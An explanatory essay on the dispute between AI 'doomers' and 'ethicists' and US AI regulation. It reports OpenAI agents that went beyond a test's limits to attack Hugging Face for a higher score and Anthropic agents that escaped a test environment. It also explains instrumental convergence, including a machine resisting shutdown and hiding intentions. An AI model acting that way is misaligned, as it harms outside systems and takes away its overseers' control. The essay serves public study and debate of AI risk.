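# The feud between AI "doomers" and "ethicists" and its effect on AI regulation in Washington

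## Who are the "doomers" and the "ethicists"?

Two loose groups of researchers and advocates in the United States want the government to regulate artificial intelligence, but for different reasons. The "doomers" fear that a future AI system could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The "ethicists" fight harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of the low-paid workers who label its training data. Many people in both groups dislike these names. The two groups were criticising each other before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a subject for Congress, and they have continued to do so in Washington since.

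In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) made the best-known argument that the quarrel could hurt both camps. They argued that both camps, like the public, think AI poses serious risks and want rules for it, and that each has some influence in Washington. But many on both sides spend their effort attacking the other, they wrote, so the camps have not formed a united front and "are helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" working for companies and investors that oppose rules of either sort.

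Arnold and Toner saw signs that the lobbyists were winning in the dozens of AI bills that had gone nowhere and in the Senate's "AI Insight Forums", which produced a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more spending on AI. This is good evidence that Congress had stalled, but much weaker evidence that the feud was the cause. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that regulating AI over industry's objections "was always going to be a tall order." They also proposed policies, such as independent audits and liability rules, that each camp could support for its own reasons.

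Arnold and Toner both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Arnold, a lawyer, led the analysis at its Emerging Technology Observatory and has since left. Toner had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the doomers' work and provided the money to start CSET. When she joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the company published a colleague's praise for her thinking about AI's "long-term risks" (OpenAI, 2021). In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who removed its chief executive, Sam Altman; he was back within days, and she left the board. CSET now lists her as its executive director. Her background is therefore closer to the doomers', though their essay faults many doomers for treating existing harms as trivial.

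### The doomers

The doomers' central term, "existential risk," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* quotes his 2002 definition: a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." An engineered plague that killed everyone would count, and so would a world dictatorship that never ended. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) already named machine intelligence among the technologies that might decide whether humanity has a future.

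Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, did more than anyone to turn this general worry into a worry about AI. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces him back to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of technology enthusiasts that also included Bostrom and Shane Legg, a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Around 1998, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible because he expected it to end human suffering. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a system benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2010 he nevertheless introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. The ethicists have noticed how many of the people who fear advanced AI come from the same small scene as the people who build it.

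Yudkowsky's organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built its case on an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would produce a cleverer machine, which could do the same, and that human intelligence would soon be far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk from this "intelligence explosion". The explosion would produce a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. It would outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion as chess programs already do at chess.

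Doomers think a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. In an NPR report on The Public's Radio, Martin Kaste reduced the fear to a question of logic, asking how a company that builds something smarter than people would keep it on their side. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Some doomers think it can be solved with enough time and money. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks time is running out, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported when he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

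Two other organisations, both of which lobby in Washington, brought the doomers' case to a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the leading example of a frontier model, a term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The term is awkward to write into a statute because the models it covers change as the technology improves. In May the Center for AI Safety, led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

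Justen finds that as the doomer camp grew, it became less exclusively concerned with extinction and took up job losses, child safety and the concentration of power in a few companies. The shift may be partly tactical. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

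### The ethicists

The ethicists began by measuring algorithmic bias in existing systems, meaning patterns in a system's behaviour that disproportionately favour or disfavour certain people. A hiring program, for example, might mark down résumés because they read like a woman's. Justen dates the field to the mid-2010s and credits much of its early energy to 2016 research that exposed racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. Researchers at universities and AI companies then built an academic field around fairness, accountability and transparency, with its own annual conference, FAccT.

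Timnit Gebru is probably the best-known of the ethicists. She and Margaret Mitchell, who worked together at Google, helped devise "model cards", short documents explaining what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now use them widely. Google pushed Gebru out in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, though the company maintained that she had resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such work outside the industry. Joy Buolamwini, who studied the errors that facial recognition makes on darker-skinned women, founded the Algorithmic Justice League.

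In their September 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders noted that many leaders of this camp are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, though they admitted that nobody had counted. They thought many of these leaders drew on their own sense of having been harmed by an algorithm.

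The ethicists' most visible policy voice in Washington is the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017. It now writes at least as much about the power of large AI companies as about bias. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) records that its co-director Amba Kak was on a Washington panel about AI and China policy in September 2026 with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general. The camp also includes civil-rights organisations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than two hundred national groups, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law were fighting discrimination in hiring, housing and lending decades before software made the decisions. They see biased algorithms as a new way of breaking long-standing anti-discrimination law. The ethicists' ideas reached the White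 House in 2022, when its science office issued the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles without legal force.

The camps differ in subject matter, but *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of their dispute to different estimates of the chance that someone will be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control. Doomers generally think this will eventually happen if the technology keeps developing, while ethicists generally put the chance of it in the foreseeable future at close to zero. People who accept the doomers' estimate will struggle to see why résumé software should come first, and those who accept the ethicists' will wonder why serious people are discussing extinction.

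But Bristow and colleagues also find that the two groups have different values, and would still have them if they agreed about the odds. Doomers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of people not yet born, while ethicists tend to give priority to the people who are worst off now. Ethicists also see the causes of harm as mainly social, whereas doomers look for a technical fault to fix.

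### The opponents of binding rules

Both camps also face companies, investors and officials who oppose most binding rules on AI. According to Arnold and Toner, these opponents usually argue that regulation would stifle innovation and hand the lead to China, and that the harms are small or imaginary. Others add that delaying AI would mean cures come too late.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated this outlook in its purest form in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. He called AI a philosopher's stone that could cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and concluded that impeding its development "is a form of murder" (quoted in 404 Media). Under the heading "The Enemy", he listed ideas he blamed for demoralising society, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "social responsibility". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own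 cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case had he stopped before the list. Arnold and Toner found the list useful as evidence that a prominent opponent of regulation did not distinguish between the two camps, which see themselves as very different.

Officials have taken up the cause too. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Regulatory capture is when a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example through a required safety test that only large companies can afford. Critics outside the right have made the charge as well. In 2023 the essay on Schneier on Security made much the same complaint about rules that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg supported at the time.

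Sacks was also at the centre of the fight over preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A weak national AI law with a preemption clause could immediately override a stricter law in California. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told Sacks and another adviser to recommend federal legislation that would preempt state laws. The Daily Signal reported a backlash from conservatives, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri.

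This third party is no more uniform than the other two. Altman signed the statement on extinction, and his company builds frontier models and lobbies over the rules for them. The doomers disagree about Anthropic. Justen, whose employer takes money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), says people around Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical for building what it warns against, while people around the foundation tend to see it as a careful firm that can set a standard for the others.

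### Where the labels mislead

The more polite names for the camps, "AI safety" and "AI ethics", are also confusing. Bristow and colleagues point out that the doomers' concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. Ethicists also worry about safety problems, such as police arresting a man because a face-matching program made a mistake. *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's 2023 guide to the factions, says "AI safety" used to cover practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. By June 2024, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone claimed to support AI safety but meant different things by it. "Existential risk" is ambiguous too, since some ethicists apply it to dangers that threaten the existence of a particular community.

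The larger objection is that people in AI don't divide neatly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues list questions on which they disagree: whether machines will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether the power of the AI companies is undemocratic. People's answers may correlate with their camp, but many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect AI to transform society the way electricity did, and reject both the utopian and the apocalyptic stories. Another group, the "AI populists" whom the writer Jasmine Sun described to Qureshi (2026), see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They exert influence mostly through protests and votes against data centres.

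The ethicists have also become harder to distinguish as a group. Justen thinks they have merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to the technology's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. He calls this opposition "Bluesky AI", after the social network, though its members might well describe it differently.

I think this weakens Arnold and Toner's thesis somewhat. Bristow and colleagues believe that the press and social media overstate the conflict, but they don't count who feuds with whom. They also accept that the stereotypes influence public debate and make it harder for people to trust each other, so even a feud between caricatures can do harm. The practical difficulty is that a truce would need someone who could speak for each camp, and nobody can. Soares could not commit Anthropic to anything, and the Leadership Conference does not answer for DAIR.

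Some people have never belonged to just one side. The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* in September 2023 that the doomsday risks are real but are no reason to stop talking about present harms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are less intelligent than they look, which is an ethicist's theme. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and at a Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023 he asked for a federal agency to oversee AI.

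## What do the ethicists say against extinction warnings, and how do the doomers answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, caused a bitter dispute two years before ChatGPT. In 2020 some Google staff asked the company's ethical AI team, which Gebru led with Mitchell, what to consider when building them. Gebru had no paper to send, so she forwarded tweets by the linguist Emily Bender, and the two then wrote a paper with several colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) was about the models' financial cost, environmental harm and tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Bender came up with the parrot image. A parrot that speaks coherent sentences will impress anyone who hears it, Gebru told The Markup, but it is only repeating things, and a language model likewise predicts words from patterns in text. Gebru lost her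 job over the paper after she refused Google's demand to take her name off it, according to TIME.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was cited in the first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, as evidence that AI "with human-competitive intelligence" endangers humanity. More than 33,000 people eventually signed the letter. Within ten days, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected that their paper had warned against mistaking fluent text for intelligence. They blamed the harms on the people and companies that build and deploy the systems. They wanted laws on transparency and the treatment of workers, and thought a debate about imaginary digital minds would get in the way.

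The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May and drew a wider set of critics. Lajoie and Sridhar rejected it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, although both belong to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Bengio, who had signed the statement. In June *Nature*'s editors asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. In passages that the AI Now Institute reproduced, they argued that belief in an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They said this belief also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak told *Nature* that the industry's letter-writers were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

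Much of the public first heard about the extinction warnings in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of human extinction at 10%, 20% or far more. A researcher's public resignation from Anthropic helped set off the panic. Within days, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slowdown. The ethicists and their allies on the left responded with arguments that mostly date back to 2023.

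### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also distrusted the timing of the warnings, which came just as people of different political leanings were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

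Other writers described more of these harms that month, several of them in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is about weapons that AI already helps to direct with minimal human oversight. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), added that exaggerating AI's power is itself harmful. It encourages armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready, and it makes people who don't know the technology likelier to accept its mistakes. If he is right, such exaggeration can contribute to harms like misdiagnosis as well as distract from them.

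Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, objects to extinction warnings on moral grounds. In an argument reposted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and those in countries close to climate catastrophe. She said that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the danger to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

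One of the fullest replies is *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* by Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the doomers' side. He argues that the distraction claim makes two assumptions. One is that the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI's possible harms, so each article about extinction displaces one about biased hiring. But extinction stories might also bring new people to the subject, some of whom go on to read about hiring, and the ethicists' concerns could get more attention overall. Häggström calls this an empirical question, and the two early studies he cites tentatively support the second possibility.

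The other assumption is that the danger isn't real. Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right, effort spent on it is wasted even if no other work suffers. If she is wrong, preventing everyone's death is hardly a distraction from the harms of AI. So the distraction claim can't show that extinction warnings are mistaken, and it is persuasive only to people who already think they are.

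Lennard's point about timing is weak for a simpler reason. An independent investigation in late August had examined how OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and that is enough to explain a warning in September.

Whittaker's objection is harder to dismiss, because it is about whose danger counts. Few prominent doomers propose waiting to address present harms. Hinton ranked replacement by smarter machines as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but in the same sentence he called for urgent action on both. Still, the ranking matters when a Senate committee has time for only one hearing. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that standard, hardly any harm the ethicists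 study would ever take priority.

Some writers on the left now see no need to choose between fearing AI and regulating it. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argued that recent reports of AI's destructive power are a reason both to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". His essay appeared in *The Nation* on the same day as Lennard's in *The Intercept*, so writers on the left are now divided over whether extinction warnings are a distraction.

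### Does doom sell the product?

"Criti-hype" is criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its product's power and so helps to sell it. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021, but Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* traces the idea to the alarm over Facebook around 2019, when many people thought that disinformation on the site had decided elections. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this belief supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers want a medium that can change people's minds. Brian Merchant made the same argument about OpenAI in the *Los Angeles Times*. He wrote that frightening the customers does no harm when "what you're selling is the fearsome power that your service promises."

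Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), focuses on investment rather than the customers Merchant had in mind. When AI insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, he argues, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and demands unprecedented investment, since a machine that could destroy everyone would also be worth a massive share of society's resources. The warnings have not hurt business. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case against Anthropic, whose researchers had just warned of an "intelligence explosion". It observed that companies like Anthropic regularly issue such warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

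The best evidence against this story is that Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence long before he had a product to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a debate he had on the subject with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology, so he is unlikely to have been preparing the market for a product he would release a decade later.

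Alexander, a psychiatrist who has blogged about AI for years, also argues that people with no financial stake in AI are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did have a financial stake, risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

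This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but not that the fear is correct, since being good at machine learning research doesn't make someone good at forecasting humanity's future. Alexander also overstates Hinton's independence, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak out. And a company can make commercial use of a belief its founder sincerely holds.

It is less obvious than Seymour supposes that doom sells. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report which warns that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and regrets that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport means to show how absurd the AI companies' behaviour is, but his comparison also counts against the criti-hype argument, because nobody would expect such a report to sell more trucks. Investors may react differently from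 drivers, but even they seemed unsure in September, when, as Lennard conceded, AI shares fell during the latest round of warnings.

Gebru's answer to this is weak. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they were about to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to. If talk of doom explains both selling shares and not selling them, nothing the companies do could count against her theory.

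The theory also depends on claims about AI's power being exaggerated, and that has become harder to maintain. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the mathematics of fluids. A system that does this may well have learned by predicting words, as the parrot analogy holds, but the analogy has proved a poor guide to what such a system can do. Leigh Phillips's reply to this kind of criticism, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), was published the day after Seymour's essay. Phillips agrees that the hype is real, but wants unions and the state to confront the dangers together without dismissing them as hype or treating whistleblowers as "tech bros". Criti-hype is a good reason to read a company's warnings sceptically, but it is little help in judging whether the product is dangerous.

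### Are the warnings a bid for regulatory capture?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Musk, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended, as did senior people from OpenAI and Google. Two days later Gebru criticized such arrangements in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. She said the executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable products. They then lobby to police themselves, she said, and so avoid being "liable through existing laws," which she called regulatory capture.

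Alexander says the most popular of the corporate-plot stories is that AI companies want rules that shut out smaller firms. David Sacks accused Anthropic of something similar in 2025, though he was complaining of too much regulation, while Gebru complains of too little. *Nature*'s editors were closer to Gebru's view when they wrote that fear of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating the industry.

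The White House standards fit Gebru's description well, because companies that sign a voluntary standard look responsible without taking on any legal duty. It is much less clear that extinction warnings had anything to do with the standards. In the clip of the ceremony that Goodman's programme played, Trump talked about the size of the industry and keeping the American lead. Officials who think the doomers are cranks also talk this way about the race with China. Voluntary standards are also unlike what most doomers ask for, such as the halt to training that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

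Alexander mainly defends the sincerity of the warnings. In 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. According to the *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept steering the conversation back to how to raise more money. The commercially minded people at OpenAI seem to have considered the plan a nuisance, which would be surprising if it were a commercial plot.

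But sincerity is the wrong test for regulatory capture, because an honest man can design a rule that happens to suit his company and may find it easier to believe in for that reason. Hedley's coalition might have slowed a dangerous race or kept newcomers out, and we can't tell which from Amodei's private beliefs in 2017. We would have to look at the text of the rule to see who has to obey it, what compliance costs a small firm, who checks, and whether an injured person can still sue. Gebru's charge holds up well against voluntary standards. It would not apply to a binding law that still lets injured people sue, even if many executives had signed a statement about extinction first.

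### Do the warnings meet the standards of risk assessment?

Gebru sometimes treats the absence of evidence for superintelligence as too obvious to argue about. She told Duran that when journalists ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods don't exist", she tells them she is not the person they should be asking, implying that whoever claims they do exist should have to prove it.

According to Häggström's essay, a proof of the doomers' case would have to cover three premises. The first is that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the mental skills required to take over the world. The second is that they could do it fairly soon. The third is that, unless its makers take great care, the machine may put some goal of its own ahead of human welfare.

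He argues from biology that such a machine is possible. Evolution found the human brain by a crude local search, and it would be bizarre if that search had hit on the best possible brain. He was more tentative about the timing. He wrote in June 2024, when GPT-4 was the natural comparison, and he admitted that it was better than him at some things and worse at others. The mathematics of September 2026 makes his guess of "not too distant" look more plausible than it did then.

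The premise about goals is the one that sounds like science fiction to outsiders, and it rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making more paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that machines with very different final goals tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. The paperclip machine can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire resources, and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. Häggström adds that it wouldn't need a robot body if it could persuade or deceive people into doing the physical work.

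He says the framework has survived more than a decade of criticism but is not "written in stone", and he doesn't present any of this as proof. He says it would be reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that all is well.

Events in the summer of 2026 added some facts to the argument. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were taking a test. To get a high score, they went beyond the limits of the task and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The independent investigation released in late August alarmed many people in the industry, according to *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December.

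The attack on Hugging Face is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Nobody asked the agents to break into anything. They broke into the company's computers because that helped them reach their goal, not out of malice. The episode also shows that hundreds of agents can work together on something their makers did not intend, and that one of the best-funded laboratories in the world could not keep them inside a test.

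The hack shows much less about extinction. A high score is a modest goal, and a takeover would require surviving determined human opposition, which is much harder than breaking into one company. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation of the previous ten days "absurd and irresponsible". He had already complained about a viral retelling of the hack that read like science fiction.

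The ethicists hold the companies responsible for the incidents. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, told the *New York Times* in October that the companies were responsible for the failure to apply standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Ethicists have made this kind of argument before. Gebru had told The Markup that describing language models as if they were people lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems, and a headline about "rogue" agents describes them that way. But Milanov's explanation is compatible with the doomers', since poor security and an agent's behavior can both contribute to an attack. The incidents also fit badly with Gebru's contrast between faulty products and powerful ones, because these agents were unreliable enough to ignore their limits and capable enough to attack another company.

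Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has tried to describe what better evidence would look like. In a *WIRED* article of 10 November 2026, she separated real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated extinction claims and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment, with what AI Now's summary of the article calls its "rigorous standards, techniques, and methods". Engineers who assess systems such as reactors and aircraft define what a system is for and where it will operate, list the ways it can fail, trace each failure to its consequences, and estimate from tests and operating records how often it will happen. They then compare the result with a limit set in advance. The psychologist Pinker (2026) also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, though he is not an ally of the ethicists on most issues.

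By that standard, the doomers' numbers are poor. Alexander reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found a research nonprofit, spoke of even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Kokotajlo says about 80%. A regulator would not accept a range like this from an aircraft engineer without a method behind it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the whole chain of reasoning, from intelligence explosion to lethal misalignment, speculative.

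The doomers can reply that nobody has operating records for an event that would happen only once. Reactor designers also had to reason about meltdowns before the first one, but they could calculate from known physics. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do when it is ten times more capable. Khlaaf is right that the extinction estimates therefore lack a sound basis, but so does the estimate that the risk is close to zero.

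Khlaaf's standard counts against the doomers' probabilities, but it would probably hurt AI companies more, a consequence that neither camp has made enough of. In aviation and nuclear power, the operator has to show that the machine is safe before it runs, rather than critics having to show that it will crash. If regulators applied that rule to AI, a laboratory that could not explain why its agents would stay inside a test could not run them. Current Affairs makes much the same point in the title of its piece *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, and adds that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it ends in extinction.

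### Is the ideology behind the warnings objectionable?

The ethicists' most personal argument is about where the doomers' ideas come from. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they called the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap heavily. Transhumanists want to improve the human body and mind through technology, effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to try to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because the paper repeatedly connected the same few people, including Bostrom, to one ideology after another. Gebru was mainly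 interested in how eugenics, the project of breeding better humans, had influenced the people who want to build human-level AI.

Häggström reports that Torres concludes from this history that ethicists should not trust the doomers now, even when they call for a slowdown. Torres argues that the doomers share their roots and their dream of a technological utopia with the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In Torres's view, the two groups disagree only about whether the machines are safe enough yet, and the doomers will join the race once they think someone has solved the alignment problem. Torres also regards superintelligence as a Western and colonial project that could not bring anything good even if the machines obeyed their makers.

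Gebru told Duran a version of this in November 2026, saying the warnings carry a "coded message" that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. This is at least a fair description of how the leading AI companies justify themselves. Häggström, who had thought it absurd to pair doomers with accelerationists, concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing.

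He has little patience for the rest. He accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology", page after page of searching for links between the movements and discredited ideas such as racism and eugenics. His most damaging example is their quotation of Hinton's remark that takeover by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out the last fourteen words, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent action, and this made him sound like the kind of person they were warning about.

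The genealogy doesn't work as an argument about risk. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and social scientists who despise his politics use it every day. Whether a machine could escape human control depends on the machine and the people running it, not on the intellectual ancestry of those who first worried about it.

The ethicists' objection to the doomers' values is stronger than the intellectual genealogy they use to make it. A person who counts trillions of possible future people can make almost any present injustice look small. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, finds this reasoning among people who expect superintelligence, who think the possibility of extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". The group sees the same priority in spending, such as OpenAI's grants for research on controlling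 superhuman systems. But people can fear extinction without accepting this longtermist argument. Häggström still accepts it but has largely stopped using it in public, because it is simpler to tell people that AI could kill them and their families within years. He also thinks the longtermist argument may have misled ethicists into believing that the matter could wait.

Torres predicts that the doomers will eventually join the race to build AI, but their behaviour so far is mixed. The prediction fits Altman and Amodei fairly well, since both warned of disaster and both built the thing they warned about. It fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he has moved steadily away from his early enthusiasm and now wants nobody to build it. An ethicist deciding whether to sign a joint letter with Yudkowsky's institute would learn more from that record than from the acronym TESCREAL.

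## What do the doomers say against the ethicists, and how do the ethicists answer?

The doomers' main complaint is that the ethicists have picked the smaller problem. Soon after Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru, whom the company had forced out in 2020, and he replied that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over. Bristow and colleagues report a ruder version of the complaint, that the ethicists are rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Doomers also say that ethicists refuse to see what AI can do, and that nobody could turn their calls for justice into engineering or law.

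### Are present harms too small to come first?

Meredith Whittaker answered Hinton within days, in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She found it "stunning" that anyone would deny that the harms AI already does are existential. She heard a rich man with money in AI startups saying "Those aren't existential to me". Whittaker had organised Google's staff against a military drone contract, and she also faulted Hinton for his silence, saying she did not see him at any of the rallies. She says the company forced her out in 2019, which it denies. Gebru's former colleague Margaret Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at Google, according to Fortune (2023). In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Hinton explains that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and kept quiet about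 her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

This affects Hinton's reputation, and perhaps whether Whittaker would ever sign a letter with him, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

The case for his ranking rests on a calculation of expected deaths. Futrelle reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance comes to 800 million expected deaths, which is the average over a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that no one does. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the remaining 0.1% chance comes to 8 million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. The harm from a biased hiring program looks tiny beside either number.

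The calculation depends on the percentage that goes into it, and Hubinger offered his as a personal view. It isn't based on a record of past cases, so it fails the engineering standard that Heidy Khlaaf would apply. Using 0.1% instead sounds more modest but has the same problem, because nobody has measured that number either. An ethicist who thinks the chance is one in ten million gets 800 expected deaths from the same calculation, and many ordinary harms are worse than that.

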